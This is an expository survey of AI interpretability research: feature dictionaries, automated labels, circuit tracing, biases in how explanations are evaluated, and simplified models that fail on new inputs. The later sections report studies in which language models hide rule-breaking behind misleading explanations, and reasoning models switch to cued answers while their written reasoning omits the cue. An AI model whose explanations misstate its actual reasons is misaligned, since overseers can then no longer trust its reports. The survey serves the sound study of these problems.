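Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary by total description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations to a given accuracy. Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 features. Naming one takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096, and stating its strength might take another 8. If 40 features are active, the description is 40 × (12 + 8) = 800 bits long. With 65,536 features, naming one takes 16 bits, so each active feature takes 24 bits in total. The larger dictionary therefore gives a shorter description only if 33 or fewer features are active. If we chose by the number of active features alone, we would pick the larger dictionary at 39 or fewer.

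Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tried their approach on images of handwritten digits. The best dictionary contained features for line segments, rather than for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This result seems sensible, and the method gives researchers a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. But the method measures length in bits, and a shorter description is not always easier to read, just as a zip file is smaller than the original text but harder to read. The three researchers therefore also require that people be able to understand each feature independently of the others.

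### Putting a feature into a sentence

A feature in a dictionary is only a list of numbers, so somebody has to say what it stands for. Researchers usually collect the passages on which the feature is most active and have a language model write a short description of what they share. In the 512-neuron experiment, another model then predicted the feature's activity from the description alone. Most scores for these descriptions are still based on this kind of prediction.

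Early attempts to apply the same procedure to neurons mostly failed. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a result for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, but only 5,203 of the descriptions (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

An accurate one-sentence label can still omit a lot. Labels are based mostly on a feature's strongest activations, so they tend to leave out what happens when the feature is weakly active. *God Help Us* describes a feature labeled "God" that could also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

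A label also usually describes when a neuron is active but not what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta. One of its neurons pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatically written label doesn't mention John, so someone reading it would miss what the two contexts have in common.

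### Translating activations into text

Labelling gives each feature one description for all inputs. In 2025, researchers began to publish more general tools that describe the activations on a particular input in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations in place of some of the words in a prompt and to answer questions about them in text, such as what the model is thinking about. The question and the length of the reply determine the size of the explanation, and the reply leaves out anything the user didn't ask about without showing that it is missing.

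Because the reply is fluent, a reader can't tell from the text whether it is faithful. Karvonen and colleagues tested their tool by training models on extra information and then checking whether the tool could recover it from the models' activations. It could recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that did not appear in the input text. This is a good test because the tool could not have copied the answer from the prompt, but it works only where researchers already know what there is to find. Nobody has that knowledge of a superhuman model's reasons for a move or a prediction.

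*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and another part answers questions about the model's behaviour using only this list. Researchers can check the answers by running the model. A reader can also inspect the list, which makes it easier to notice when an answer has nothing to do with it.

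Another possible check is to have a second model reconstruct the activations from the text alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction error measures how much was discarded. A small error doesn't prove that the words carry their usual meanings, since two models trained together could develop a code in which a phrase stands for something else.

### Tracing a circuit

Features and labels show what a network represents, but not how one representation leads to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the connections between features. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes one of the results. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the language model Claude added a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for candidate rhymes were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second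 line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

To make such a diagram, called an attribution graph, the researchers first build a replacement model by swapping the network's neurons for the sparse features of a cross-layer transcoder (*Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). This is the same kind of tool that turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table in the experiment with two pairs of inputs. While a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations at one point in the network, a transcoder imitates the calculation from a layer's input to its output, so its features can be connected from layer to layer. On its own, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

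The researchers then correct the replacement model for the prompt they want to explain. At each layer and token, they calculate the difference between the original model and the replacement, and add it to the graph as an error node. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Error nodes affect later features, but the graph doesn't show what they mean or what caused them. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws information from, without explaining why it draws on those words.

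The full graph is still far too large to read. Pruning removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output, and a person then sorts the remaining features into named groups. Heavier pruning and coarser grouping both make the graph smaller. Researchers can measure the influence lost in pruning and the share that flows through error nodes, but the effect of the grouping depends on the judgment of whoever does it.

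In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including the rhyme, come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the researchers say they saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's announcement, the work took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, and that judgment is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, although they did test many of their accounts by changing features and watching the output.

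### The claim that neurons were readable all along

Much of the error in these graphs comes from replacing the network's own parts. By late 2026, several groups had argued that this replacement may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. They traced circuits directly through the neurons, which requires no dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error.

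*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. That evidence included a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Other neurons seem to start with one idea and extend to related ones during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

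A neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations one looks.

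According to *I Can See Everything*, this 90% is not comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. The older one required a short description to predict most of the variation in a neuron's activity, whereas the newer one is a judgment about whether a neuron's activations share a meaning. For GPT-2 XL, the model in the older study, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate of about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. That estimate and the 1.7% are for the same model, but they still measure different things.

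The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's average error in predicting text by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone.

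So an account based on neurons also depends on a chosen threshold, below which activations count as weak, and leaves a measurable amount unexplained. The 2.9% is an average over text, and like an agreement rate, it doesn't show where the harm occurs.

Shone and Dunlap's study, which Anthropic published in November 2026, supports part of Cammarata's case. It examined what neurons add to the output and found that, in the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neuron for "John", for example, responds to unrelated texts but contributes the same thing to each. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found practical uses for neurons chosen by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most strongly and their effects on the output. These neurons steered a model about as well as trained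 methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Not everyone accepts the wider claim. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) says the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and other unusual inputs. Two teams using different methods got similar results, so neurons are probably much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023, though the exact share of readable neurons is much less certain.

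If the claim holds, researchers could skip the dictionary and its reconstruction error, and features would no longer depend on the dictionary's size. They would still have to explain many parts. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, but it has 307,200 neurons. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations, the share that Tigges and colleagues kept in their model, would leave about 24,000 for each token. At one label per second, a person could read the labels for all the neurons in three and a half days, but considering every pair of neurons once at that rate would take about 1,500 years.

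Most of those pairs won't matter, but somebody has to find out which ones do. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda objects that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, even dangerous, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Shone and Dunlap's own results show that combinations matter for ordinary facts too, so a reader can understand every neuron involved and still not know what they do together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved stood for something related to that fact.

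When superposition still seemed the main obstacle, Olah (2023) anticipated this difficulty in *Interpretability Dreams*, asking what would happen if researchers separated all the features and found too many to understand. Olah hoped that features come in families, each of which a reader could learn as a single chunk. Some language models, for example, appear to have neurons that each detect a particular word in a particular language, so one description with blanks for the word and the language covers them all. Most of Olah's examples came from image models, where members of a family often differ only in something simple, such as angle, size or colour.

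Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to break models down completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on problems that affect safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

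## How evaluation rewards simplicity

Each method in the previous section can produce many explanations of the same model, depending on the limits a researcher sets. Researchers need some way to choose between these explanations, and they will tend to choose the ones that score well on whatever they measure. An evaluation that measures how much people like an explanation, or how short it is, can favour explanations that misdescribe the model.

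### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is the most faithful one possible in a given form, such as a decision tree. A persuasive explanation need not be dishonest, but it gives up some faithfulness to suit its readers, for example by being shorter or closer to what they already believe. The boundary is blurred because the form can include a size limit. The most faithful tree with ten levels counts as descriptive, but Herman gives cutting a deeper tree down to ten levels as an example of persuasion.

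Herman's argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers test explanations on people, measuring things like trust and understanding.
2. People trust and understand an explanation better when it matches their expectations.
3. A method that fits those expectations can therefore outscore a more faithful one, even when the expectations are wrong.
4. Methods with the best scores get into print, and other researchers imitate them.
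5. Over time, explanation methods come to fit biases that most people share, and nobody knows how much faithfulness this has cost.

Herman proposed two remedies. Researchers could first produce the most faithful explanation they can, say a tree 40 levels deep, and simplify it in a separate step, which would let them measure what the simplification costs. Alternatively, they could write the reader's expectations into the quantity that the method minimises, by adding the term

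C × Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

where uᵢ is the output the reader expects for input i, eᵢ is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how far the reader trusts their own judgment over the explanation. This term pulls the explanation towards the reader's beliefs, right or wrong, but at least it makes the strength of the pull explicit. Herman acknowledged that collecting what each reader believes would be expensive and that the result would be incomplete.

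### Tests of the argument

Herman's position paper contained no experiment, and later work supports some steps of its argument better than others. The closest experimental test is *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025), which studied the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second model that scores responses roughly as people would. The reward model receives only the text of a response, so it can't check whether the explanation matches what the language model did.

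Ferreira and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems together with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. When they generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But much of the accuracy gain probably didn't come from using the solution, because accuracy rose even more, from about 56% to about 79%, when the book held the solution to a different problem.

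Their other task gives clearer evidence. The model had to fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions. Selecting the highest-scoring response raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. Admissions of stereotyping rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Misleading explanations became less common when the researchers also told the reward model how the answer changed without the forbidden information. The experiment tested hidden rule-breaking, not brevity, but it supports the third step of Herman's argument, that selecting explanations for how they read can make them less faithful.

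The first step looks weaker, at least for machine learning conferences. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample. They record what the papers claimed and don't assess the quality of the tests. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the survey did not cover.

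Evaluations can still rely on human judgment without a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% of whom had checked explanations against expert knowledge. This check favors explanations that agree with experts, so it is least useful where a model outperforms them. Almost half had chosen a method partly because it was popular, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it, which fits Herman's account of imitation.

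### Size as a stand-in for understanding

Many methods reward simplicity before anyone reads the explanation. LIME's complexity term, Ω, penalises a surrogate model for having more parts, and Herman notes that the LIME paper explicitly uses complexity as a stand-in for interpretability. Counting parts is easy and gives the same result every time. But new concepts slowed readers more than extra lines did in the alien experiments, so a count can miss much of what makes an explanation hard to follow. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating the benefit of having few parts as a hypothesis to test for each task.

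Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, examined one such measure. It applies to feature attributions of a text and is the entropy of the words' weights, after rescaling them to add up to 1:

S = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

If one word has all the weight, S is 0. If five words share it equally, S is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A lower S means the explanation points to fewer words.

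Three annotators compared pairs of explanations from 24 versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text. They largely agreed on which explanation was simpler (correlations between annotators of 0.84 to 0.92). They agreed much less on which one emphasised the words they would have noticed (0.21 to 0.35) or made more sense (0.23 to 0.32). Their choices of the simpler explanation correlated only weakly with their choices on each of the other two criteria (just below 0.3). These figures are rough because there were only three annotators, but simplicity may be tempting to measure because people agree about it.

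On all four datasets that Sinha and colleagues tested, the best classifier had more complex explanations than the worst one. Someone who picked a model for its simple explanations would therefore tend to pick a less accurate one. In 67 of 72 cases, the researchers also found no significant relationship between how complex the explanations were and how much people disagreed about the texts.

The abstract, published as *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, adds that simpler explanations don't necessarily match the words people give as their own reasons. The poster reports that they tend to match, but random baselines also produced significant correlations, so this evidence is inconclusive.

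### Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Evaluations based on people's ratings can favor unfaithful explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanation was misleading as when the explanation revealed the bias.

Ratings sometimes favour faithful explanations. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), participants gave the most faithful explanations the highest scores for accuracy. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted a language model less when its explanations were deliberately unfaithful. People can evidently detect some unfaithful explanations. The risk of rewarding one is greatest when the truth is unwelcome, as with a biased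 model, or when readers can't notice the error.

Researchers can give people a task instead of asking for ratings, but the choice of task matters. Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one, with an actual decision. Both used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. The AI explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

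In the proxy task, a kind of simulation test, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, a different group judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
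| Actual task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: judged correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

From the proxy task, a designer would have expected no difference in accuracy. On the real task, people were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw the list of ingredients, but they still preferred it. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

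Participants in the proxy task found the lists more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making real decisions skipped that effort and followed the AI, perhaps taking the harder explanation as a sign of competence. In a smaller study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Making people attend to the explanations seems to change which kind they prefer.

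Participants doing the actual task gave higher ratings to the explanation that other participants had found harder, so people don't simply rate the easiest explanation highest. The experiment is evidence against using either ratings or simulation tests as a substitute for measuring decisions, but it covers only one subject area and two kinds of explanation, and few participants in such studies are experts.

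### Scoring feature labels without people

Sparse autoencoders produce far too many features for people to evaluate, so language models do most of the scoring. In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, a description's score was the correlation between the neuron's real activity on each token and the activity GPT-4 guessed from the description.

Newer tests replace this expensive simulation with yes/no questions. In "detection", a model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the score in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders:

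label score = (number of passages classified correctly) / (number of passages).

These scores influence which designs researchers adopt. For instance, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports scores for a language model whose neurons are rarely active. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 of that model's neurons, then used each label to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

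Features score well on this test when a short description is enough to identify them. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" is easy to label and score. A feature that has complicated exceptions, or that represents a concept only the machine has, will tend to score badly however important it is in the model. A test with only 20 passages can also easily miss a rare exception.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

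In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels can score highly even when the network has learned nothing. They compared Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to versions with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

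In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared. This removed any consistent relationship between words and activations, and scores fell almost to chance. A random network that represents each word consistently can pass some of the structure of language through its layers, and the autoencoder finds that structure.

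The labels for the random networks may well be accurate, since some features do respond to a single word, but they don't describe anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. The score did not reflect this difference, which is much of what researchers would want to know.

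This result doesn't always hold. An earlier Anthropic experiment found that label scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. In another study they cite, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The researchers suggest that text is unusual because many of its concepts appear rarely and correspond closely to particular words.

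Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the test by keeping the trained language model and randomising part of the autoencoder. Some autoencoders had directions or activation patterns fixed at random values, and others had directions that could move only slightly from a random start. Their labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for those of fully trained autoencoders. The scores were also close for finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

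The gap of 0.03 in label scores may still be real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran SAEBench's label test on one autoencoder and found that differences above about 0.016 were unlikely to be noise from the test itself. But the score could not reliably separate autoencoders that differed in only one setting, the comparison researchers usually need. Chanin also notes that a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody could check the label score against artificial features, because these have no meaning in ordinary language.

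The test passages can inflate scores too. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined Neuronpedia's fuzzing results for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model. The software had cut most of the passages so that the feature's strongest activation fell on the middle token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It scored 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that were given the labels. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the software had marked, but a rule that used only the number of marks, not their exact positions, still scored 96.9%.

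OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar flaw because it lists each neuron's most activating passages first. A rule that predicted activity only in the first five passages reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's guesses. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, so its score may be somewhat too high.

The language models probably weren't exploiting the position of the marks, since they rarely chose the answer the middle token suggested in the few cases where it was wrong. On passages cut at random places, a small open model's guesses had a correlation of 0.194 with the real activity when it read the correct label, and 0.019 when it read another feature's label. Labels therefore contain real information, but a raw score doesn't show how much. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score achievable without reading the label, and Heap and colleagues recommend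 routine comparisons with random networks.

### The law asks for concise explanations

Organisations in the European Union also have a legal reason to keep explanations short. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them, and Article 12 requires organisations to communicate with people about their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

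The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret.

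The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

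The standard therefore requires both faithfulness and brevity, but brevity is easier to enforce. A customer can see at once that an explanation is too long, but usually can't tell whether it describes the procedure the company applied. A regulator with access to the system is better able to check.

The Court's suggestion can satisfy both demands for a single decision. When A, B and C are yes and D is no, the four-input model from the first section returns no. The explanation "Changing any one of the four would have produced a yes" is short and exactly right, although it doesn't cover changes to two inputs. The rules may also change. EU member states agreed their position on amendments to the regulation in October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union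 Institute, which concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

### Why tests with people are still necessary

The Court required an intelligible explanation because people need to understand a decision in order to contest it. A full list of a credit model's weights would be faithful, but it would not help a customer contest a decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise point out that an explanation can be accurate but useless, such as telling someone that the decision would have been different if they were younger. In their survey, 44.1% of respondents had struggled to explain results to the people who were meant to use them.

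Measures of faithfulness aren't enough to evaluate an explanation, partly because they capture different things, so a feature attribution method can pass one test and fail another. Explanations can also help people in ways that only a test with people would reveal. In the actual task with pictures of meals, participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% when it explained them.

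Herman's argument is therefore a reason to change what human tests measure rather than abandon them. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend testing whether an explanation improves people's performance on a specific task, instead of asking whether they find it plausible or satisfying. Researchers can measure faithfulness separately. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested the faithfulness of several methods and also ran a study of them with 36 people.

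How researchers combine the two measurements can decide which method ranks higher. In an invented example, a bank uses 1,000 past applications to compare two methods of explaining its loan model.

| Method | Size | Average rating by customers (1 to 5) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 rules | 4.4 | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
| Long | 9 rules | 3.5 | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |

If the bank ranks the methods by rating alone, the short one wins, even though it predicts the wrong decision for 180 applicants. If the bank first requires an agreement rate of at least 90%, the long method wins because it is the only one that qualifies. A third method with 200 rules, an agreement rate of 99.9% and a rating of 1.2 would also qualify, but it would lose to the nine-rule method on rating. The minimum therefore excludes popular explanations that are wrong too often, while the ratings still count against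 explanations that nobody can use.

The result depends on the minimum the bank sets. At 80%, the short method would rank first again, so the bank should choose the figure before it sees the ratings and base it on the harm a wrong explanation could do. It could also replace the ratings with a test of whether customers can spot mistaken refusals. Even then, the agreement rate alone would not show whether most of the long method's 50 errors involved one group, such as self-employed applicants.

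## How simplified accounts fail on new inputs

The bank in the last example measured its explanations on 1,000 past applications. If next year's applicants are different, perhaps because the bank has started lending in another country, the 95% agreement rate may no longer hold. The one-line explanation of the four-input model lost accuracy in the same way when B and C were always yes. People often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar circumstances, where the agreement rate is least informative.

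### Matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

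The networks had two layers. The first appeared to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the matching bracket through a mechanism called attention. For the current position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q. For each position it can draw on, it computes another list called a key, k. The weight it gives to position j is

weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

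where q · k means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The weights add up to 1, and the positions whose keys best match the query get the most.

Each key and query was a list of 32 numbers, too many to visualise, so Friedman and colleagues simplified them in two common ways. In the first, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the lists varied most, and kept only the first few. In the second, they used clustering to sort the lists into groups, and replaced each list with the centre of its group. They fitted both methods to 1,000 training sequences. They then ran the network with the simplified keys and queries and compared its predictions with those of the intact network.

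When a pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with other bracket types, a simplified version with four dimensions agreed with the original network nearly 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version differed from it considerably. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have expected the network to fail where it succeeded. The two also differed on deeper nesting. The original predicted about 75% of brackets correctly in sequences nested up to 20 deep, but a version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

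Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them, and the keys and queries strongly distinguished odd depths from even ones. The simplified versions kept this distinction but lost precision about the exact depth, so they often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low.

Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error with a different simplification, which replaced the graded attention weights with attention that puts all the weight on the best-matching position. This version was faithful on unseen structures, but it slightly outperformed the original at unseen depths. Suppose the correct bracket gets 40% of the weight and two brackets of another type get 30% each. The simplified version picks the correct bracket, while the original blends all three and may predict the wrong type. A researcher who described the network as "looking up the matching bracket"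 would have overestimated its accuracy at unseen depths.

### Computer code

Predicting brackets is an artificial task, so the researchers also trained somewhat larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head (a unit that computes one set of attention weights) at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original network got right. Agreement was consistently lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training, than for Java. But it did not discernibly drop for Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other nearby clues also indicate which bracket comes next.

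The drop also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. In one network, simplifying a single head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. That head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the name and copy what followed. Friedman and colleagues call such tasks more algorithmic, because the network has to use one particular feature precisely. Losing precision in one feature does little harm when many local clues point to the same answer.

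### Why the dropped part matters later

Singular value decomposition keeps whatever varies most in the data used to fit it, which may not be what determines the output. Suppose a network represents each input by two numbers, u and v, and answers yes whenever u + 10v is above zero. On familiar inputs, u is 5 or −5 and v is 0.1 or −0.1, in every combination. A one-dimensional simplification keeps u, which accounts for 99.96% of the variation, and drops v. It gives the same answer as the network on all of these inputs, because 10v is only 1 or −1, too small to change the sign of u + 10v.

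On new inputs, v is 1 or −1, so 10v is 10 or −10 and v determines every answer. The simplified version leaves out v, so it agrees with the network only half the time. Refitting it to the new inputs would not help, because v still accounts for only 4% of the variation and the method would drop it again.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting a simplification to a wider range of inputs might close some of the gaps they found, but a network may represent a feature weakly because it is rare in training or hard to compute, even though the network's behavior on unusual inputs depends on it. They compare this problem to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids and so could never have revealed the cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

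The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. In another artificial task, where networks turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, faithfulness didn't drop for a new verb and dropped only slightly for longer sequences. A drop in faithfulness on new inputs is common in these experiments but not inevitable, and its size can't be assumed to hold for a large language model.

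Later work supports this concern but does not settle how large the problem is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a simplified stand-in, such as a cross-layer transcoder, may contain circuits that the original model lacks, and that this problem grows as researchers rely more on stand-ins. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the stand-in, the original model may still have one. The survey recommends testing whether causes identified in the simplified model correspond to causes in the original, and training simplified models so that they do.

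### Written reasons that omit a cue

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is also a simplified account of what the network computed. Researchers test this account by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. If the reasoning leaves the cue out, a reader who trusts it will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the cue.

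In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases involving written cues. By the study's main measure, their reasoning acknowledged the cue 69.7% of the time, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation.

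That measure used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second procedure counted any keyword match as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Cue given to the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
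| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two rates for the professor differ so much that neither means much without knowing how an acknowledgment was defined. A keyword search would count any answer that mentions the professor as an acknowledgment, even if the model then gives other grounds for its answer.

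In the earlier test that Young adapted, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The higher figure isn't evidence that reasoning has become more faithful, because Young used more explicit cues and a broader standard for acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed between the tests.

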